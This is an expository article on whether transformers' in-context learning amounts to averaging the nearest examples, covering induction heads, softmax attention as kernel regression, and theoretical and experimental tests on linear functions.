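# Does in-context learning average the nearest examples? The hypothesis and its tests on linear functions

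## In-context regression and the two predictors at issue

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a capable model continues with "dog", although the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. They typically prompted it with 10 to 100 examples of a task. Despite the name, they left open in a footnote whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern it met in training.

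One hypothesis about how a model gets from the examples to the answer is that it finds the examples whose inputs most resemble the new input and averages their outputs. Another is that it works out a rule that fits all the examples and applies it to the new input. These are hard to tell apart with French nouns, because it is hard to say what either procedure would output. Much of the research has therefore moved to regression, the task of predicting a numerical output from a numerical input, where both procedures give exact predictions. Below, the "context examples" are the input-output pairs in the prompt, and the "query" is the new input whose output the model must predict.

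### Transformers and attention

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. For text, a preliminary step cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and assigns each token a vector, as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) explains for mathematicians. The sequence passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already there, so the results of earlier layers carry through.

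Attention happens in units called heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The names come from databases, where a query retrieves the value stored under a matching key. To compute its output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query vector with the key vector of every position available to it (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results). It divides each dot product by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives one score per position, s₁, s₂, and so on. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

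αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

These weights are all positive and sum to one, so the head's output is a weighted mean of the value vectors. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives an example with scores 0, −1 and −2, where the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the best match's weight to 99.995 percent. A head can therefore blend many positions or put nearly all its weight on one, depending on how large its scores are. Because the head always takes a weighted mean, averaging is a natural first guess about what a transformer does with context examples.

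The query of a regression prompt is its last input. It is different from the query vector of an attention head, which every head computes separately for each position in the prompt, including the context examples.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs through another learned matrix. Models of the GPT family also apply a causal mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. The softmax then gives those positions zero weight, so the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. Training adjusts the matrices by gradient descent, a long series of small changes that lower a measure of the model's error.

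### The regression experiment

A language model's training data are so large and varied that success on a prompt is weak evidence of in-context learning, because the training data may have included many examples of the same task. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch only on regression prompts, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

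To make each training prompt, a program draws a function f from one fixed probability distribution and inputs x₁, …, xₙ₊₁ from another. It computes each output yᵢ = f(xᵢ) and arranges the values as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. A linear function of d variables has the form f(x) = w · x, where the weight vector w holds d coefficients, so drawing a function means drawing w. In the most common version, the program draws each coefficient and each input coordinate independently from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

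The prompts contain no text. Garg and colleagues padded each output with zeros to the length of an input, and a learned linear map carried inputs and outputs alike into the transformer's internal space. A second linear map reads a single number off the model's final vector at each input's position, and that number is the prediction for the output that follows. The causal mask keeps the model from seeing this output in advance. One pass over one prompt therefore yields a whole series of predictions: the first from no examples at all, the second from one example, and the last from n. Training minimises the squared error over the whole series, averaged over random prompts:

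L(θ) = E [ 1/(n+1) · Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ ( M(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁) )² ]

Here M is the transformer, θ is the set of all its weights, and E is the average over random functions and inputs. Each step of gradient descent uses a new batch of prompts with newly drawn functions. Because the functions don't repeat, memorizing them doesn't lower the error. The model lowers it by learning a procedure that uses examples of an unfamiliar function to predict its value at the next input.

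For the test, the experimenter freezes the weights, draws a new function f, gives the model a prompt (x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x_query) and compares its prediction with f(x_query). How much the new function differs from those used in training depends on the number of input dimensions. Garg and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts in each, which makes 32 million functions. With 20 input dimensions, even the closest of these to a given test function is a poor approximation of it. Predicting with the best weight vector seen in training would leave an error of around 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1, and the trained transformer did far better than that. In one dimension, a line has only two coefficients, and 32 million draws cover their usual values densely. The training set therefore almost always includes a line very close to the test line, unless the experimenter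 deliberately draws the test line from outside the usual range.

Under Garg and colleagues' definition, a model in-context learns a class of functions, up to some tolerance, if its average error stays within that tolerance on prompts from the two stated distributions. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has learned a line f(x) = ax + b only if it recovers a and b from the examples. A model that did so could extend the line to any x, but one that meets only the first standard might not be able to.

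Other papers have since adopted this set-up, with varying details. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes it from Garg and colleagues and four follow-up studies. *Learning without training* (2025) uses two-dimensional inputs and 100 context examples. Naim and colleagues worked in one dimension, with an intercept b, and tried uniform and two-peaked distributions as well as the normal one. Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) also uses lines with an intercept, allows noise in the outputs, and replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which drops the softmax and so permits negative weights.

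### Averaging and fitting

With the prompt in numerical form, both hypotheses become formulas. The simplest kind of averaging is k-nearest-neighbour averaging, or k-NN:

ŷ = (1/k) · Σ yᵢ, summed over the k context inputs closest to x_query

The rule averages the outputs of these k neighbours with equal weight and ignores the other examples. Studies of in-context regression usually use k = 3. If the prompt has fewer than k examples, the rule averages the outputs of all of them.

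A kernel average, which statisticians know as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator after two papers of 1964, replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one:

ŷ = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query) · yᵢ / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x_query)

The kernel K is a positive number that shrinks as the two inputs move apart. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − x_query‖² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly K shrinks with distance. The prediction approaches the output of the nearest example as σ approaches zero, and the mean of all the outputs as σ grows without limit.

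Least squares chooses the weight vector ŵ that minimises the total squared error on the context examples, Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŵ · xᵢ)², and then predicts ŷ = ŵ · x_query. When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest. If the rows of X are the context inputs and y is the vector of outputs, the minimum-norm solution is ŵ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of X, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix.

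Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the only example is x = (1, 0) with y = 3. The first coefficient must be 3, but the second could be anything. The minimum-norm rule uses the shortest coefficient vector that fits, so it sets the second to 0 and predicts 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6 for the query (2, 5). If the unknown coefficients come from a distribution centred on zero, as in the usual experiment, zero is also the best guess for the second coefficient, so minimum-norm least squares is the optimal predictor on noise-free prompts of this kind. Once the inputs span all d dimensions, which takes at least d examples, least squares recovers w exactly.

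For a line with an intercept there is an explicit formula, which Hagiwara uses as the training target:

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V) · (x_query − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means of the context inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. The prediction is the mean output plus a correction for how far the query lies from the mean input. Two distinct points determine such a line, so Naim and colleagues left the first two predictions in each prompt out of their error figures.

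### One prompt, several answers

For the function f(x) = 2x, with context inputs 1, 2 and 3 and query 5, the model receives the numbers 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 and must predict the next one. Three-neighbour averaging takes the mean of the outputs 2, 4 and 6 and predicts 4. Least squares uses the mean input 2, the mean output 4 and the slope C/V = 2, and predicts 4 + 2 · (5 − 2) = 10, which is correct.

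Each of these predictions can be written as a sum a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + a₃y₃, where the label weight aᵢ determines how much the context output yᵢ contributes.

| Predictor | Label weights on the outputs 2, 4, 6 | Prediction at query 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 0, 0, 1 | 6 |
| 3-NN | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4 |
| Kernel average (Gaussian, σ = 1) | 0.002, 0.076, 0.922 | 5.84 |
| Least squares, no intercept | 0.36, 0.71, 1.07 | 10 |
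| Least squares, with intercept | −1.17, 0.33, 1.83 | 10 |

The averages differ, but none exceeds 6. When the weights are positive and sum to one, the prediction always lies between the smallest and largest context outputs, whatever the kernel or the number of neighbours. Least squares can predict outside this range because its label weights need not be positive or sum to one. Here they sum to more than two without an intercept, and one of them is negative with an intercept.

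The original papers use the name "averaging" for a method that does not average the nearest examples. Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with least squares, nearest neighbours, and a method they called averaging. This last method averages the products of outputs and inputs to estimate the weight vector, ŵ = (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and then predicts ŵ · x_query. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) and *Probing In-Context Learning* (2025) call it the "averaging estimator" and list nearest neighbours separately. It is a crude way of fitting a line and does not use the similarity between inputs. With many inputs from the standard normal distribution, it converges on the true weight vector, and it avoids the matrix inversion that least squares requires. With other inputs it can be far off. In the running example it estimates the slope as (2 + 8 + 18)/3, or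 about 9.3, and predicts 46.7 at the query, because the squares of the inputs 1, 2 and 3 average 4.67 where the method needs them to average 1. The curve relevant to whether the model averages its nearest examples is therefore the one labelled "nearest neighbors", not the one labelled "averaging".

Linear functions are a good test of the averaging hypothesis because the right answer is known at every query, however remote, and the experimenter can make the predictions of averaging and fitting differ by any amount. If the query in the example moves from 5 to 50, least squares predicts 100, while three-neighbour averaging still predicts 4. But at the query 2, in the middle of the context inputs, 1-NN, 3-NN, the Gaussian kernel and least squares all predict 4, so a transformer that answers 4 there could be using any of them.

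## Where the averaging hypothesis comes from and what it claims

The idea that transformers average their nearest examples comes from research on text. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied the weights of trained language models to try to work out which algorithms the models run. They found a pair of attention heads that together find an earlier passage and copy what came next, and they compared this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm. A later paper on regression credited the researchers with a numerical formula that is not in their paper.

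### The induction head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks, and named it the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the mechanism makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation in four steps:

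1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" puts most of its attention weight, at every position, on the position just before. At "Dursley" it therefore adds a copy of "Mrs" to the vector. That vector now holds both the token "Dursley" and the token that preceded it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes the key vector at "Dursley" from the copied part, so this key vector encodes "Mrs".
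3. At the second "Mrs", the head computes its query vector from the current token. This query vector fits the key vector at "Dursley", their dot product is large, and the softmax gives that position most of the weight.
4. The value vector at "Dursley" carries the token "Dursley" itself. The head adds it to the vector at the second "Mrs", which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

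The mechanism needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it connects, and before the first layer, the vector at "Dursley" holds no information about the word before it. The mechanism hardly depends on what the tokens are. Elhage and colleagues found that these heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

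*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour. Any head counts as one if, on a repeated string of random tokens, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's probability. This behaviour sometimes leads to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had developed induction heads, because they favoured "Dursley".

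### Approximate matches

An induction head completes the sequence A, B, …, A with B. This exact-match copying explains little of what language models do with a prompt, since a new question rarely repeats an old one word for word. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that a related circuit might complete A\*, B\*, …, A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B "in some space". They called this a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of pattern completion, and suggested that such circuits account for most in-context learning in large models.

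The examples come from a language model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. One head, given an English sentence and its French and German translations, attended at each point to the word in an earlier language that had to be translated next. Another handled a small classification task. Each line of the prompt held two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal ("March fish: 0"), 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon, where the model has to predict the label, the head placed about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, compared with about 25 percent if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although the latter also contains the word "bird". Both heads also met the strict definition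 on random tokens.

The classification head takes something like a weighted vote among the earlier labels, which is the closest the paper comes to averaging. But the digits in this task are only names, so a head that puts 65 percent of its weight on "0" and 35 percent on "2" makes "0" the most likely next token. It doesn't produce the weighted average, 0.7.

Olsson and colleagues also wrote that an induction head amounts to "using the previous context as data points for a nearest neighbor algorithm". Such algorithms improve with more data, so they argued that the heads should make tokens late in a text easier to predict than early ones. They measured in-context learning by the same comparison, subtracting the model's average loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token of a text from its average loss at the 500th. This measure covers everything a model picks up from the preceding text, including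 names, style and repeated phrases. Their claim about "most in-context learning" is therefore mainly about ordinary text, and only a small part of it concerns prompts made of input-output pairs.

### How strong the evidence was

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

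Both changes could have had a common cause, so the researchers altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key vector at every position with the one before it, which makes the first of the two layers unnecessary. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token matters, at least in small models. The team also removed individual heads from the small models, but not from the large ones. They graded their own case as follows:

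| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, they raised the possibility that other combinations of heads form at the same point in training and, above some size, account for more of in-context learning than induction heads do.

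These grades apply to induction heads in general, and the evidence for approximate matching was weaker. It consisted of a few example heads, which Olsson and colleagues rated as showing only that it was plausible, and an argument that the known mechanism would extend naturally to more abstract features. They said they could not yet prove that induction heads match approximately in general.

### A proof of soft matching

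D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that an induction head can do this for order-k Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. In their experiments, each sequence has its own randomly drawn table of these probabilities, which the model has to estimate from the sequence. Earlier researchers had assumed that the induction head finds exact repetitions of the last k tokens and counts which tokens followed them. When k is large, such repetitions are rare, so the counts are unreliable.

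The proof constructs a two-layer transformer explicitly. The first layer has k heads, and each copies the token from a fixed number of places back, so that every position holds its own token and the k tokens before it. The single head in the second layer compares the last k tokens of the sequence with the k tokens before each earlier position s. If oₛ is the number of places where they agree, and each agreement adds β to the attention score, the predicted probability of token m is

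P(m) = Σₛ exp(β·oₛ) · [xₛ = m] / Σₛ exp(β·oₛ)

where [xₛ = m] is 1 if the token at position s is m, and 0 otherwise. This is a kernel average. The distance is the number of places where the two contexts disagree, and the "outputs" are zeros and ones. Suppose k = 2, β = 1, and there are three earlier positions, whose contexts agree in two places, one place and none. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As β grows, only exact matches count, and the formula becomes the simple counting rule. At β = 0 every position counts equally, and the prediction is just the frequency of each token.

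A construction shows only what a transformer could do, so D'Angelo and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers, including some standard ones with feed-forward networks, on sequences with k = 2 and five different tokens. The attention weights followed the predicted pattern, with weight on partial as well as full matches. In one version of the task, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations. The models trained on that version gave more weight to agreement on the recent token than on the older one, so training had adjusted the distance to suit the data.

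However, induction heads learn to use partial matches only when doing so helps. In another version, different contexts had unrelated continuations, and a special token at the start of the sequence gave the models a different way to steady their estimates. These models attended only to exact matches and the start token.

This result is the best support for the averaging hypothesis on discrete tokens, but it does not transfer directly to regression. Two tokens either match or don't, so the distance cannot reflect near matches such as 2.9 and 3. Averaging is also less limiting when the target is a probability. An average of zeros and ones can reach any probability between them, except when the token has not yet appeared in the sequence or is the only one that has. The value of a linear function often lies outside the range of the outputs in the prompt, where an average of those outputs cannot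 reach it.

### From tokens to numbers

A regression prompt x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_query has the layout an induction head needs. A previous-token head can copy each input xᵢ into the vector at the position of its output yᵢ. At the query, a second head can compare x_query with the copied inputs and return a kernel average of the outputs.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that part of this happens with continuous data. The researchers trained a simplified two-layer transformer on pairs of random real-valued vectors, an "item" and a "label", with squared error as the loss. The query was an exact copy of one item, and the model had to return that item's label. Of the 19 quantities that could change during training, only three grew large, and each corresponds to one part of an induction head: each label attends to its item,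 the query attends to the label whose item matches, and the last layer outputs that label. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, training went much the same way.

So an induction head can form with real-valued vectors and squared error. But the labels in this task were assigned to the items at random, so there was no rule to fit, and a model could succeed only by looking up the matching item. The experiment does not show what a transformer learns when the query matches no earlier input and all the outputs lie on one line.

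Naim and colleagues extended the idea to regression. They credit Olsson and colleagues with the conjecture that an attention-only model generates values by averaging the three nearest neighbours, and they repeat this attribution in the "3NN" row of their results. They tested the formula and rejected it as a description of their models.

The attribution is wrong in its details. Olsson and colleagues do not specify a number of neighbours, average numerical outputs or run regression experiments. They do make a general comparison with nearest neighbours, describe matching by similarity, and remark that one might think of the classification head as "learning a simple function in context". Elsewhere, Naim and colleagues summarise the proposal more accurately as a learned mechanism of copying and comparison.

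The choice of three neighbours may come from Garg and colleagues, who used three-neighbour averaging as a baseline and did not propose it as the transformer's algorithm. A failure of the three-neighbour formula therefore counts against the proposal by Olsson and colleagues only to the extent that the two agree.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

"The model averages its nearest examples" can mean at least three things, depending on what counts as near. An interpretation that allows more freedom in defining "near" predicts less.

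**Plain k-NN in input space** uses the ordinary distance between inputs and leaves only k to choose. For each k, it predicts one answer per prompt, so a single clear miss refutes that k. Changing the output of an example outside the k nearest must not change the prediction. As the query moves, the prediction must stay constant until the set of neighbours changes, then jump. For example, with context inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the function f(x) = 2x, 1-NN predicts 4 at the query 2.4 and 6 at 2.6, so a model that answers 4.8 and 5.2 is not using 1-NN.

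In a kernel average with a learned distance, training can determine which inputs count as similar, for example by giving some coordinates more weight than others. This version of the hypothesis therefore doesn't specify in advance which examples matter most. At the query 2.5 the correct answer is 5, and a kernel that gives equal weight to the inputs 2 and 3 and almost none to 1 also predicts 5. Whenever the correct answer lies strictly between the smallest and largest outputs in the prompt, some set of positive weights produces it exactly, so one correct answer of this kind is not evidence for or against averaging.

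The kernel version still makes real predictions, provided that the distance stays the same from prompt to prompt:

- The prediction never leaves the range of the context outputs.
- Raising one output, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the prediction.
- The weights depend only on the inputs, so doubling all the outputs doubles the prediction.
- The ratio between the weights of two examples stays the same when a third example joins the prompt.

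A clear violation of any of these predictions would refute the averaging hypothesis. But if its defenders may pick a new distance for every prompt, only the limit on the range still follows from it. The last two predictions no longer follow because the weights can then change with the outputs and with the other examples. The second no longer follows because a new distance could shift weight away from the output that rose.

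Olsson and colleagues proposed that the head matches examples by the similarity of vectors computed by earlier layers, which can contain information about the whole preceding context. As long as the head still averages the original outputs and nothing changes the result afterwards, the prediction stays within the range of those outputs. But the proposal does not require the prediction to stay in that range. It allows the prediction B to differ from the earlier output B\*, and in the translation example Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process the head's output further.

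With that freedom, averaging and fitting can give the same answer. Suppose the context inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are 2, 4 and 6, and an early layer stores the ratio yᵢ/xᵢ at each example. An attention head then averages the stored values 2, 2 and 2, and a later layer multiplies the result by the query 5. The model answers 10, as least squares would, even though its attention head only averages. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the original work, noted a less artificial case in a 2023 comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Von Oswald and colleagues had shown that a repeated mechanism resembling an induction head could learn a linear model in context by simulating gradient descent.

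No set of predictions on regression prompts can refute internal matching in this loose form. To test it, a researcher has to say beforehand which internal vectors the model compares and what it copies, measure the attention weights, and then change the vectors to see whether the answer changes as expected. In the classification example, the researchers did part of this by defining the correct category themselves and measuring how much attention fell on it.

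The tests on linear functions apply directly to plain k-NN and to the kernel average with a fixed learned distance. The term "averaging account" refers only to these two. It excludes internal matching, which is compatible with a model that fits a line.

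## How softmax attention averages outputs, and when it stops doing so

A single softmax head computes a kernel average when it passes on the context outputs unchanged and its attention scores fall with distance from the query. Training produces such heads in some settings. In others, it produces a head that multiplies its average by a constant, or a pair of heads that subtract one average from another. The prediction can then fall outside the range of the outputs in the prompt.

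### From dot products to distances

Most theoretical work on this question simplifies the prompt. Each context example takes up one position, which holds the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query takes up the last position, which holds (x_query, 0). No previous-token head then has to bring an input and its output together. Suppose the head's value vectors contain only the outputs, and its key and query vectors depend only on the inputs. At the last position the head returns

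ŷ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q / T) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q / T)

Here kᵢ is the key vector of example i, q is the query vector at the last position, and T is the temperature, which divides every dot product. In a standard transformer, T is √d, where d is the number of entries in each key or query vector.

The dot product is related to the squared distance between the two vectors:

‖kᵢ − q‖² = ‖kᵢ‖² + ‖q‖² − 2 kᵢ · q

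If all key and query vectors have length 1, this gives kᵢ · q = 1 − ½‖kᵢ − q‖², and therefore

exp(kᵢ · q / T) = exp(1/T) · exp(−‖kᵢ − q‖² / 2T)

The factor exp(1/T) is the same for every example, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total, leaving the Gaussian kernel with σ² = T. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and the resulting bandwidth, σ = √T, which is d^(1/4) with the standard scaling.

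With 64-dimensional vectors the bandwidth is about 2.8, which is very wide given that two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. An example that matches the query perfectly gets only 1.28 times the weight of one that points in the opposite direction, so the head returns nearly the plain mean of all the outputs. To concentrate on nearby examples, training has to lengthen the key and query vectors, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If both become ten times as long, the bandwidth falls to 0.28, measured with the vectors scaled back to length 1.

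Santos and colleagues also identified the attention rule that matches plain k-NN. It gives equal weight to the k best-matching keys and none to the others. Softmax never does this exactly, because it gives every example some positive weight. Lowering the temperature brings a softmax head arbitrarily close to 1-NN, but no temperature makes it give equal weight to three neighbours at different distances and nothing to a fourth. A single softmax head therefore doesn't naturally compute the three-neighbour formula that Naim and colleagues tested.

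If the key vectors differ in length, a factor exp(‖kᵢ‖²/2T) stays in each weight and favours examples with long keys, however far they are from the query. Some models rescale their key and query vectors to a common length, but many do not. Which examples count as near also depends on the learned matrices. If the same matrix A produces both keys and queries, the head measures distance between Axᵢ and Ax_query, which is the "learned distance" version of the averaging hypothesis. Standard transformers use separate matrices, although *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that sharing one matrix has little effect on performance.

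Whatever the scores measure, the softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the prediction stays within the range of the context outputs. On a noise-free linear function, Σ αᵢ(w · xᵢ) = w · (Σ αᵢxᵢ), so the head returns the function's value at the weighted mean of the context inputs instead of at the query. Its error depends entirely on the gap between those two points. A weighted average can close the gap when the examples surround the query, but not when they all lie on one side of it.

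The bound assumes that the head returns the outputs at their original size. The value and output matrices can multiply them by a constant μ, in which case the limits are μ times the smallest and largest outputs (in reverse order if μ is negative). A single head with μ = 1.4 can exceed the largest positive output by up to 40 percent.

### How training sets the width of the window

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, asked which bandwidth gives a head the lowest error on its training tasks. They fixed μ at 1 and scored each example by xᵢᵀMx_query, so the matrix M is the only thing training can change. In the simplest version of their set-up, the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, which makes their lengths equal. The functions come from one of two families:

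- affine functions, f(x) = l(w · x) + b, where w is a random direction and l and b are random numbers between −L and L;
- hinge functions, f(x) = l₁ max(w · x, 0) + l₂ max(−w · x, 0) + b, which can have different slopes on the two sides of the origin.

In both families, L is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope a function can have. The outputs in the prompt have random noise with variance v.

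Collins and colleagues proved that the best M is a multiple of the identity matrix, M = m · I. The head is then a Gaussian kernel average with bandwidth 1/√m (for positive m). The size of m depends on the ratio Λ = nL²/v, where n is the number of context examples. For hinge functions, up to constant factors that depend only on the dimension d,

Λ^(1/(d+2)) ≤ |m| ≤ Λ^(2/(d+2))

For affine functions, the lower exponent is 1/(d+4), and the upper exponent also differs. The theorem requires noise that is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

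The formula reflects a familiar tradeoff in statistics. A wide window averages away the noise but includes distant examples whose outputs differ from the right answer, so a narrow window works better for steep functions and a wide one for noisy outputs. With more examples, the head can use a narrower window because enough of them will lie close to the query. The window narrows extremely slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. With 20 input dimensions, a thousand times as many examples multiplies the lower bound on m by 1.4 and the upper bound by 1.9.

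In experiments with five dimensions, the trained matrix M grew with the slope and the number of examples, and grew more slowly with more noise, as the theorem predicts. The same held for cosine functions, which the theorem does not cover. Collins and colleagues then trained separate heads on affine, hinge and cosine functions of equal steepness and tested each head on all three families. The errors were similar in every combination. A head trained on affine functions with L = 1 did well on cosines with L = 1, while heads trained on cosines ten times flatter or steeper did badly.

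This experiment bears directly on linear regression, because the head was trained on straight lines and gained no particular skill with them. Training could adjust only its window, so the head learned how fast the functions change but not that they are linear.

The distance that sets the attention weights can count some directions more than others. Collins and colleagues studied functions that depend on only k of the d directions in input space: f(x) = a · (Bᵀx), where the k columns of the matrix B span the relevant directions. They proved that the best M is then a multiple of BBᵀ, so the head compares the relevant parts of two inputs and ignores the rest, even if the irrelevant parts are much larger. The proof covers noise-free outputs or prompts of exactly two examples, and M is restricted to symmetric matrices whose effect on the relevant directions stays below a limit. Under this limit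 the scores lie between −1 and 1, so the best-matching example gets at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the worst-matching one. The theorem therefore shows that the head finds the right directions, but gives little evidence about whether it concentrates on close neighbours. In experiments with ten dimensions, two of them relevant, trained softmax heads found those directions for affine, quadratic and cosine functions, but linear attention did not.

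Collins and colleagues present the softmax as essential. They proved that on hinge functions the error of a linear attention head stays above a fixed multiple of L², for any choice of its matrix and any prompt length. This is because the head's output is proportional to the query, so reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of the prediction. The head therefore can't represent the constant b or a function that rises on both sides of the origin. Linear functions through the origin have this same symmetry, so the result does not carry over to the regression task of Garg and colleagues.

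### Training on the nearest neighbour's answers

The theorems of Collins and colleagues describe the best possible weights, which gradient descent might not find. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, studied training on a task designed so that averaging is the right answer. The inputs again come from the surface of a sphere. Each has a random label, +1 or −1, independent of its position, so there is no rule to fit. The target for the query is the label of the closest context input, and only that example carries any information about the answer.

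The model is one softmax head with μ = 1. The head can also attend to the query's own position, where the label slot holds a zero, so Li and colleagues started training with a large negative number in the weight that controls this. All other weights started at zero. Because the inputs favour no direction, gradient descent then changes only two numbers: ξ₁, which multiplies the dot product between inputs, and ξ₂, which suppresses attention to the query itself. With these the prediction is

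ŷ = Σᵢ exp(ξ₁ xᵢ · x_query) yᵢ / ( Σᵢ exp(ξ₁ xᵢ · x_query) + exp(ξ₁ − ξ₂) )

The loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) in these two numbers, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Li and colleagues proved that it does not get stuck if the initial suppression is strong enough and the prompt is long enough for the dimension. Both ξ₁ and ξ₂ − ξ₁ grow without limit, so the temperature 1/ξ₁ approaches zero, the term for the query's own position vanishes, and the head converges to the 1-NN rule.

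Convergence is slow when two neighbours are almost equally close. On the unit sphere, a gap of δ between two squared distances makes the scores differ by ξ₁δ/2. With a gap of 0.1, ξ₁ must reach about 92 before the nearer example gets 99 times the other's weight, and the proof only guarantees that the two numbers grow logarithmically. To account for this, a second theorem bounds the difference between the trained head and the 1-NN rule after K training steps by two terms. The first shrinks as a power of K, faster for larger δ. The second is proportional to the probability that an example with a different label lies within δ of being the nearest. The bound holds for any test prompts with inputs on the sphere and bounded labels, including prompts unlike those used in training.

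The assumptions about the starting weights seem to matter mainly for the proof. Li and colleagues also trained heads from random starting weights, using 10,000 prompts with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. These heads came close to the 1-NN rule too, and their error fell much faster on test prompts with a gap of at least 0.1.

The result shows that ordinary training can produce nearest-neighbour averaging when the targets are nearest-neighbour answers. It does not show that training on linear functions would do the same, because there a head can lower the loss by predicting beyond the neighbours' outputs.

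### Inputs of unequal length

The standard normal inputs that Garg and colleagues used, written N(0, I), have different lengths, so the equivalence between dot products and distances breaks down. Consider a head that uses the raw dot product xᵢ · x_query as its score, with T = 1 and μ = 1. If the prompt were infinitely long, its prediction would be the mean of w · x over all possible inputs x, each counted with its probability and its attention weight. The product of the two is proportional to

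exp(−‖x‖²/2) · exp(x · x_query) = exp(‖x_query‖²/2) · exp(−‖x − x_query‖²/2)

The first factor on the right does not depend on x, so it cancels. The second is the same normal distribution, now centred on the query. The weighted mean of the inputs is therefore x_query, and the head returns w · x_query. With unlimited examples, one softmax head would solve linear regression perfectly at every query, however distant. The bound on the head's range still applies but does not restrict it here, because an infinite sample from a normal distribution has no largest output.

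This head gives more weight to an input at 2x_query than to one at x_query, and more still to one at 3x_query, so it does not favour the nearest examples. Its prediction is still correct because inputs that far out are rare enough to offset their extra weight exactly. With a true distance kernel, rarity and weight do not cancel in this way. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, the same calculation gives w · x_query/(1 + σ²), because most inputs near the query lie on the side towards the origin. At σ = 1, the infinite-context prediction is half the correct value.

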